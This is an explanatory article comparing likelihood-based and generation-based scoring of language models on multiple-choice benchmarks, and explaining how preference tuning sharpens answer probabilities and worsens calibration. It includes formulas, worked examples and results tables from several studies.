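# Log-likelihood scoring versus generation-based scoring for preference-tuned language models

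## What are the two ways of scoring a model's answers?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers measure what a model knows with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple choice. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), probably the most cited of these, has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects.

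Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options and takes the highest as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. Generation scoring lets the model write a response, then extracts an answer from the text and marks it. The two methods can give different scores for the same model. This matters most for chat models, which developers have trained further on people's preferences between responses. To learn whether that training made a model lose some of its knowledge, researchers have to compare scores from before and after, and their conclusion can depend on which method they used.

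### Probabilities and text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any input, it outputs a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities that sum to 1. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that one pass through the model yields these probabilities at every position of the input. An evaluator can therefore feed in a finished text and read off the probability of each token in it.

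Evaluators usually work with log-probabilities, because adding logarithms is easier on a computer than multiplying many small numbers. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69 and that of 0.01 is about −4.6, so a log-probability closer to zero means the text is more likely.

To generate an answer, software picks one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating these steps for each new token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs can produce different answers.

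### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and code, which produces a base checkpoint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of how such a model responds to a question. Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned checkpoint, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

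Three kinds of further training, together known as post-training, produce that change:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example responses, so the model learns the question-and-answer format.
- Preference tuning trains on comparisons between whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.
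- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a maths problem.

Lambert describes preference tuning as mostly changing a model's style, with a smaller gain in capability. If that is right, a large drop in a knowledge score after preference tuning is some reason to doubt the score.

A "base" checkpoint may already have seen much of the format that post-training supposedly introduces. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released checkpoints from every stage of training: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion more, an extension to long documents, SFT, DPO and RLVR. They deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining data, before any post-training began.

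Post-training also adds a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that wraps each message and labels it as coming from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A base checkpoint gets plain text without the template.

### One question, scored four ways

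An example is the question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?", with the options oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

**Letter scoring** shows the model the question and the options, and compares only the next-token probabilities of the four letters. The input is:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
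 A. oxygen
 B. nitrogen
 C. carbon dioxide
 D. argon
Answer:
```

Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.10 for "A", 0.45 for "B", 0.20 for "C" and 0.05 for "D". Letter scoring marks the model correct because "B" is the most likely of the four letters. The remaining 0.20, called off-option mass, is the probability of tokens that are not option letters, such as "The" or "Sure". Letter scoring ignores it. If all four letters were a hundred times less likely, the model would still be marked correct, even though it would almost never write a letter there.

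**Answer-text scoring** compares the probabilities of the options' full texts. In its usual form the model does not see the list:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
Answer:
```

The evaluator appends each option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For an input $x$ and an option $a$ made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the summed score is

$$\ell(a\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(a_j\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}).$$

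Every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short options. The common remedy is to divide by length:

$$\ell_{\text{norm}}(a\mid x)=\frac{\ell(a\mid x)}{m}.$$

Some evaluators divide by characters or bytes instead of tokens. The choice of normalization can change which answer scores highest. Suppose "nitrogen" is one token with log-probability −1.6, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens, with −2.0 for "carbon" and −0.2 for "dioxide", which is nearly certain after "carbon". Nitrogen has the higher sum (−1.6 versus −2.2), but carbon dioxide has the higher average per token (−1.1 versus −1.6) because "dioxide" raises its average while adding almost no information.

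Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, so that an option doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. The best correction depends on the test. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, compared the methods on 15 such models. Dividing by the number of characters gave the best score for all 15 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, while subtracting the log-probability without the question gave the best score for all 15 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

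A hybrid method lists the options in the prompt but still scores the text of each one. It can handle an option like "none of the above", which makes little sense when the prompt omits the other options.

**Statement ranking** drops the question as well. The evaluator writes one declarative sentence per option and compares the log-probabilities of the whole sentences:

```
The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is oxygen.
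The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is nitrogen.
The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is carbon dioxide.
The gas that makes up most of Earth's atmosphere is argon.
```

The formula is the same, with $x$ either empty or a single token that marks the start of a text. The model scores each sentence separately. All four sentences share an opening, which contributes equally to their scores, so only the endings affect the ranking. If a sentence began with the name of the gas, its score would also depend on how often texts open with a word like "Oxygen".

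**Generation scoring** puts the question and the lettered options in a user message, usually with an instruction about format. The Tülu 3 prompt for MMLU, which Lambert reproduces, includes an instruction to reason concisely and end with a sentence that gives the letter in parentheses. A response might read: "Air is about 78 percent nitrogen and 21 percent oxygen. Therefore, the answer is (B)." An extraction rule takes the letter after the closing phrase and checks it against the answer key. A classifier or a second language model can do the extraction instead. No step compares the options' probabilities, and a response from which the rule recovers no letter normally counts as wrong, even if its content is correct.

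### The leaderboard discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, noticed that its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were far below those in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the code used to run MMLU. Three implementations were in use, and the company ran all of them on the same models.

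The benchmark's original code, from Berkeley, used letter scoring. Stanford's HELM had the model produce its most probable next token and graded that token, which makes it a minimal form of generation scoring. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness scored each option's letter together with its full text. The prompts differed only in small details, such as whether "Choices:" appeared before the list.

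| Model | Original (letter) | HELM (generated letter) | Harness (letter and text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

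Falcon-40B ranked third under the original code and first under the Harness. Falcon-7B rose from last under the original code, with roughly the 0.25 expected from guessing, to fifth under the Harness. The Harness developers then changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began re-running the leaderboard.

In the table, the scores from the generated letter and from the letter probabilities never differ by more than 0.024. The large gaps are between two kinds of likelihood scoring, so the table doesn't support the way people sometimes cite this episode, as a clash between likelihood and generation. However, these were base models, and the five solved examples in the prompt showed them that a letter should come next. A chat model without such examples may well start with something else.

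Later work found the same split. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% with answer-text scoring to 72.4% with lettered options, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. This is partly because models have to learn the lettered format. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through pretraining, and its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, although answer-text scoring gave a usable signal much earlier. Strong models do better with letters. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letter and 69.0% by answer text. Gu and colleagues' evaluation standard calls for using both methods and keeping the higher score.

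### Calibration

Likelihood scoring also gives a confidence for each answer. In the letter example, the model assigns B a probability of 0.45 and the four letters a total of 0.80, so its confidence in B is 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56. A calibrated model is right on about 56% of the questions it answers with confidence near 0.56.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, and in each bin $B_m$ compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

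$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.90, and 80% of them are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.50, and 55% of them are right. The ECE is then $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. One that gave every option 0.25 and was right a quarter of the time would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score penalises that model, because it compares each option's probability $p_{ik}$ with the truth $y_{ik}$, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest:

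$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2.$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a model that gives every option equal probability scores 0.75 on four-option questions. A common variant uses only the confidence in the chosen answer and runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy depends only on which option ranks first, so preference tuning can disturb a model's calibration without changing its accuracy under log-likelihood scoring.

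### The case for each method

Likelihood scoring takes little compute. Four single-letter options need one pass through the model, and full-text options need at most one pass each, while a written answer with reasoning can take hundreds. Likelihood scoring also helps measure progress in weak models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, note that the probability of the correct answer can rise steadily during training while accuracy stays flat, because accuracy rises only when the correct answer becomes more probable than the others.

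Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, add that likelihood scoring is repeatable because it involves no text parsing or random sampling. This is very nearly true, but Gu and colleagues warn that changing the batch size or graphics card can change the model's answer when two options score almost the same. Raimondi and colleagues also claim that likelihood scoring reduces the influence of option order, which is true if the model cannot see the list of options but not if it is scored on the option letters. When Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, shuffled the options on three MMLU subjects and scored by letter, 5 of 11 models changed rank.

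One argument for generation scoring is that it tests the written output people actually use. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, argue that restricting a model to a few options can produce an answer it would not have given freely. They also object that users seldom supply a list of options, which is fair but applies equally to generation scoring on a multiple-choice benchmark. A stronger argument, at least for recent models, is that a model that has learned to work through a problem before answering can't do so if the evaluator reads only the first token. However, generation scoring depends on a rule for extracting the answer, which can fail even when the answer is correct.

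Biderman and colleagues note that many companies that sell models over the internet do not reveal log-probabilities. Evaluators can score these models only on the text they generate.

### Why the method tends to change with the model

Base checkpoints lack the question-and-answer format that written answers need, so developers mostly score them by likelihood. On MMLU, *Project Greenhouse* (2026) and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which covers 80 base models, both count the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer. Tuned checkpoints can answer in writing, so their generated answers can be scored instead. Lambert says in the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that generation became the post-training standard in about 2024.

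Each habit is sensible by itself, but together they cause a problem when someone estimates the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses through training to behave as its developers want. The usual estimate is the base checkpoint's score minus the tuned checkpoint's score on the same benchmark.

Suppose the base checkpoint gets 66% when scored by the likelihood of each answer letter, and the tuned checkpoint gets 62% when scored on its written answers. The tuned model may have lost knowledge, or the extraction rule may have missed some of its correct answers. Written reasoning may also raise the tuned score enough to hide a real loss.

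This division is customary, but papers don't always follow it. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an MMLU set-up that applies the chat template, takes the most probable next token, and falls back on the likeliest of the four letters if that token is not a valid choice. Raimondi and colleagues scored open instruction-tuned models by likelihood and closed ones by generation, and put the results in one table, where Qwen3-Coder 30B has 89.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 90.9%. The 1.5-point gap is hard to interpret because the two scores were measured differently. *MobileMoE* (2026) reports that the chat template lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 9 of 13 models, so its main comparison leaves the template out. That comparison uses written answers for MMLU-Pro but likelihood scoring for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because these choices gave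 most models their better score.

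## What does preference tuning do to a model's answer probabilities?

Preference tuning makes highly rated responses more likely and other responses less likely. If training worked perfectly, an exact formula would give the size of each change. The formula helps explain why tuned models tend to be overconfident and shows how tuning can change which answer a model ranks first.

### The objective and its optimum

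RLHF starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint. For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, it looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the responses the new model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses, so it is zero if the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

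*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. For a fixed prompt, setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Therefore

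$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Gibbs distribution in statistical physics and to control theory work from the 2000s, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

DPO aims at the same optimum. It rearranges the formula to express the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, and then trains $\pi$ directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, the loss for a pair is

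$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The constant also cancels if we compare two responses under the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

So the log-odds between two answers change by their reward difference divided by $\beta$.

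Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3. The first has 62.5% of the pair's total probability, and its log-odds against the second are $\ln(0.5/0.3)\approx0.51$. If the first answer's reward is higher by 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, tuning adds 2 to the log-odds, and its share rises to about 92.5%. If the second answer's reward is higher by 0.2 instead, the first answer's share falls to about 18%. Halving $\beta$ would double the shift in log-odds.

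### Sharpening and reordering

People often describe preference tuning as sharpening, meaning that it concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. In the pure case, tuning raises every reference probability to the same power $\alpha>1$ and rescales. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies distributions of this kind. The RLHF optimum takes this form only if the reward rises in proportion to the reference log-probability:

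$$r(x,y)=k\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\text{constant}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+k/\beta}.$$

With $k=\beta$, the odds of 5 to 3 in the example become 25 to 9, so the first answer's share rises to 73.5%. Sharpening alone cannot change the order of the answers.

Real rewards are only partly like this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour responses to which the base model gives high probability, even when the responses compared are matched on correctness. That part of the reward sharpens the model's distribution. But people also reward qualities such as correctness, tone and length, which can favour an answer that the reference model ranked lower. In the example, the second answer overtakes the first if its reward is higher by more than $0.1\times0.51$, or about 0.05. Larger leads are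 harder to reverse, and a lead of 99 to 1 would take a reward difference of about 0.46.

The formula concerns whole responses, while letter scoring looks at one token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the token-level version. The optimum multiplies each token's reference probability by $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where

$$Q=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\exp(r/\beta)\right]$$

and the expectation runs over the ways the reference model might continue after that token. The odds between "B" and "C" thus depend on the rewards of complete responses that begin with each letter. If raters like responses that open with a full sentence, all four letters can lose probability to words like "The" while the odds among the letters stay the same.

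### Why training can miss the optimum

Training may not reach this optimum, and if $\beta$ is small, missing it lowers the objective only slightly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* states the standard result that a model's shortfall on the objective equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum. With $\beta=0.1$, a model at a divergence of 1 falls short by only 0.1, half the reward difference in the example.

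*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this can lead to collapse when the reward is pass or fail. Ideally the model would spread its probability over all valid answers, but it may be unable to represent that distribution. Learning to give one valid answer every time is much easier. As $\beta$ shrinks, the penalty for lost variety matters less relative to the reward, so training tends toward the collapsed solution. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

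DPO has a different weakness. Its loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so a change that affects both equally barely affects the loss. In experiments spanning 17 families of base models, *ECHO* (2026) found that training shifted the model's final internal state in the same direction for both kinds of response. Once the shift made one token more likely than those the model would otherwise have written, generation collapsed, even though the model still ranked held-out pairs well. Across runs, ranking accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an external judge's assessment. These rankings compare whole responses, not benchmark options, but they show that a model can assign good relative probabilities and still write very badly.

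### Preference collapse

Reward models usually represent the probability that people prefer one response to another as $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. If 60% of people prefer the first, the reward difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If the reference model is indifferent between the two, the optimal tuned model gives the first response a 60% probability when $\beta=1$ and 98.3% when $\beta=0.1$, so a modest majority among people can become near-certainty in the model.

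Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse: the preferred response's share of the pair's probability exceeds the share of people who prefer it. An earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), showed that a lopsided reference model can also distort the result. At $\beta=1$ the optimum for a pair multiplies the reference and human probabilities and rescales:

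$$p(y_1)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\text{human}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\text{human}}(y_1)+p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\,p_{\text{human}}(y_2)}.$$

If the reference model assigns a response a probability of 1% and 60% of people prefer that response, the tuned model assigns it only about 1.5%. More preference data would not help, because this calculation already uses the exact human preference rate.

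Xiao and colleagues argue that the same collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where a tuned model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect, because preference data compares responses and they measured overconfidence on letters. They tested three models trained with DPO, plus Vicuna-7B, which they describe as trained with RLHF. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.22% to 20.10%.

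They chose these models partly because their calibration was poor. They used the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B instead of Meta's official chat model, whose calibration was decent, because they wanted a harder case. The range is therefore weak evidence of how badly a typical tuned model is calibrated.

### Why base models are calibrated at all

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The reason isn't obvious, since nobody trained these models to report confidence.

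Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain it through the pretraining loss. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the text that actually came next. Imagine a group of two-option questions on which a model has 70% confidence but gets only 60% right. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln0.7-0.4\ln0.3\approx0.696.$$

If the model lowered its confidence from 70% to 60%, the loss would fall to about 0.673. It could do this without learning any new facts, just by answering with 60% confidence whenever it would have answered with 70%.

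Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no rule of this kind can lower its loss there, a condition they call local loss optimality. Their argument also depends on the assumption that pretraining does not leave such easy improvements unused. This is reasonable, and weaker than assuming the model is optimal overall, but they do not prove it for real language models.

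The rule must also be easy for the model to apply. The model can adjust its confidence from the first word only if it has computed how its probability divides among the possible answers before writing any of them. This is trivial for a multiple-choice letter, because the answer is a single token.

The adjustments in the theorem and the RLHF optimum both multiply each probability by an exponential factor and then rescale. In a calibrated model, no adjustment based on confidence alone can lower the loss. Preference tuning instead adjusts the probabilities to increase reward. A reward that tracks the truth could still improve them because it adds information, but a reward for sounding typical would mostly inflate confidence.

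Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and they were typically overconfident. This confidence was measured from written answers, so the overconfidence cannot be merely an artefact of reading letter probabilities.

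Chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, also made the models poorly calibrated on the maths problems. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't determine its final answer until it has done the working. Base models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a small plurality of the samples.

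### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023 made the effect of tuning widely known. On part of MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than the RLHF model's did. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found that none included calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

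A chat model has different weights from its base model, and evaluators usually also change the prompt by adding the chat template. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of these two changes on MMLU. They tested six base models with a plain prompt, then the tuned versions both with that prompt and with the chat template. All the prompts ended in "Answer:", and they used letter scoring.

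| Model | Accuracy: base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | ECE: base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
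| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points and worsened the Brier score by 6.5 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, and worsened the Brier score by a further 1.5 points. Most of the increase in both error measures therefore came from the change in the model's weights rather than from the template.

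The effect varied widely around the average. Tuning added 32 points of ECE to Gemma 3 4B but only 2 to Llama 3.1 70B. These figures are not comparable with Xiao and colleagues' headline figures, because these cover the confidence in all four options and theirs cover only the top choice.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then put each of the four options into the conversation as an answer and asked the model whether it was correct. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 15.8 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", and 26.8 points when the model chose a phrase such as "very high". The researchers call this ownership bias, although the model had not chosen most of these answers.

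*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 22,267 open-ended factual questions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the tuned model, and the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 38 to 596. Without the chat template, tuned models still made several times as many confident errors as base models.

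The direction is probably right, but the exact ratios deserve little weight. The paper reports 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B with its template in one table and 924 in another. It also measures confidence by averaging over every token of the response, so a model that answers in a full sentence can appear more confident because of predictable words unrelated to the fact in question.

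### Which stage does the damage?

Most of these comparisons are between a base model and a fully post-trained one, so they cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT or RLVR. Under the loss-optimality argument, SFT should tend to preserve calibration on questions like those in its training data, because it minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does. RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise other objectives, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to preserve calibration.

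Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of three models: the base Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence here that preference tuning harms calibration, though it comes from a single model lineage.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on identical data from seven benchmarks. The model had already been through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.163. Average ECE fell to 0.034 after SFT, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after GRPO. They conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning damage calibration, even though both lowered ECE in this experiment. They attribute that drop to higher accuracy, which narrowed the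 gap between the model's accuracy and its inflated confidence. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can repair calibration, but it gives little indication of what damaged it.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through RLVR with GRPO on maths problems. Its average confidence on a competition-maths test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was already badly overconfident before RLVR and became somewhat more so.

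Without a term rewarding variety, a correctness reward does not reward a model for keeping any uncertainty. Ma and colleagues claim to prove that any optimal model under such a reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is too strong, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward.

SFT itself also affects the diversity of a model's responses. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured this diversity in OLMo-2-7B after each training stage. On one set of general prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. Part of the first drop may come from the chat template, which they used for every checkpoint except the base. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can raise or lower diversity,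 depending on the model and the data.

A model's answers can become less varied in style while its confidence in the facts stays accurate. This would reconcile the drop in diversity at SFT with the good calibration of the Mistral SFT model.

### Repairing calibration

The oldest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so the model's top answer stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that a single temperature adjustment largely corrected the calibration of a model trained with RLHF. This is the result we would expect if tuning only sharpened the probabilities. If it raised every option's probability to the power $\alpha$, setting $T=\alpha$ would undo the change exactly.

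Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), in which they further trained the tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answer letters. The table gives ECE for the top choice, first on new questions from the same benchmarks and then on ARC-Challenge, which they left out of training.

| Model | Same benchmarks: tuned | Temperature | CFT | ARC-Challenge: tuned | Temperature | CFT |
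|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT brought ECE on the same benchmarks down to between 2.39% and 6.51%. Xiao and colleagues say that it also generalises better than temperature scaling, but on ARC-Challenge this holds clearly for only two of the four models. Temperature scaling did better for all four models on the same benchmarks in classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of each letter separately. Temperature scaling thus removes much of the overconfidence by adjusting a single number, which fits the idea that much of tuning's effect on letter probabilities is to sharpen them.

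CFT also has a drawback for studying what knowledge a tuned model retains, because it trains the model on the kind of question in the test. A stronger version of CFT raised the Tulu model's accuracy on the same benchmarks from 62.3% to 83.4%, a change so large that the repaired checkpoint is no longer good evidence about the original one.

Other fixes change the training. Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO can push two responses apart, which cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a calibration term to the reward for correct answers. This gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct an ECE of 0.09 on a set of multi-step factual questions, compared with 0.38 for a reward based on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same (61.3% and 61.7%). Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its answer and rewarded the two parts separately.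 Across five maths benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, and accuracy matched ordinary GRPO.

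## When does a sharper distribution change a benchmark score?

People often say that likelihood accuracy is misleading for tuned models because tuning makes their probabilities overconfident. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared scoring methods for four models on questions about what a speaker means by an ironic remark, a metaphor or a hint. Letter scoring worked best for three of the models. The fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, was trained with RLHF and did slightly better when it wrote its answers. They suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged the calibration of this model's log-probabilities.

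A letter score falls only if the model's highest-probability letter changes on some questions. Sharpening the next-token distribution doesn't change which letter that is, so poor calibration alone can't explain a lower score.

### Letter scoring

Suppose tuning raises every next-token probability to a power $\alpha>0$ and then divides by a total $Z$ so that they sum to 1. For any two option letters $i$ and $j$,

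$$p_i>p_j\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{Z}>\frac{p_j^{\alpha}}{Z}.$$

Raising the letter probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 sharpens the distribution, but the most probable letter stays the same. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The model's answer is the same, so it gets the same mark. This holds for any change that preserves the letters' ranking by probability, even if the exponent differs from question to question.

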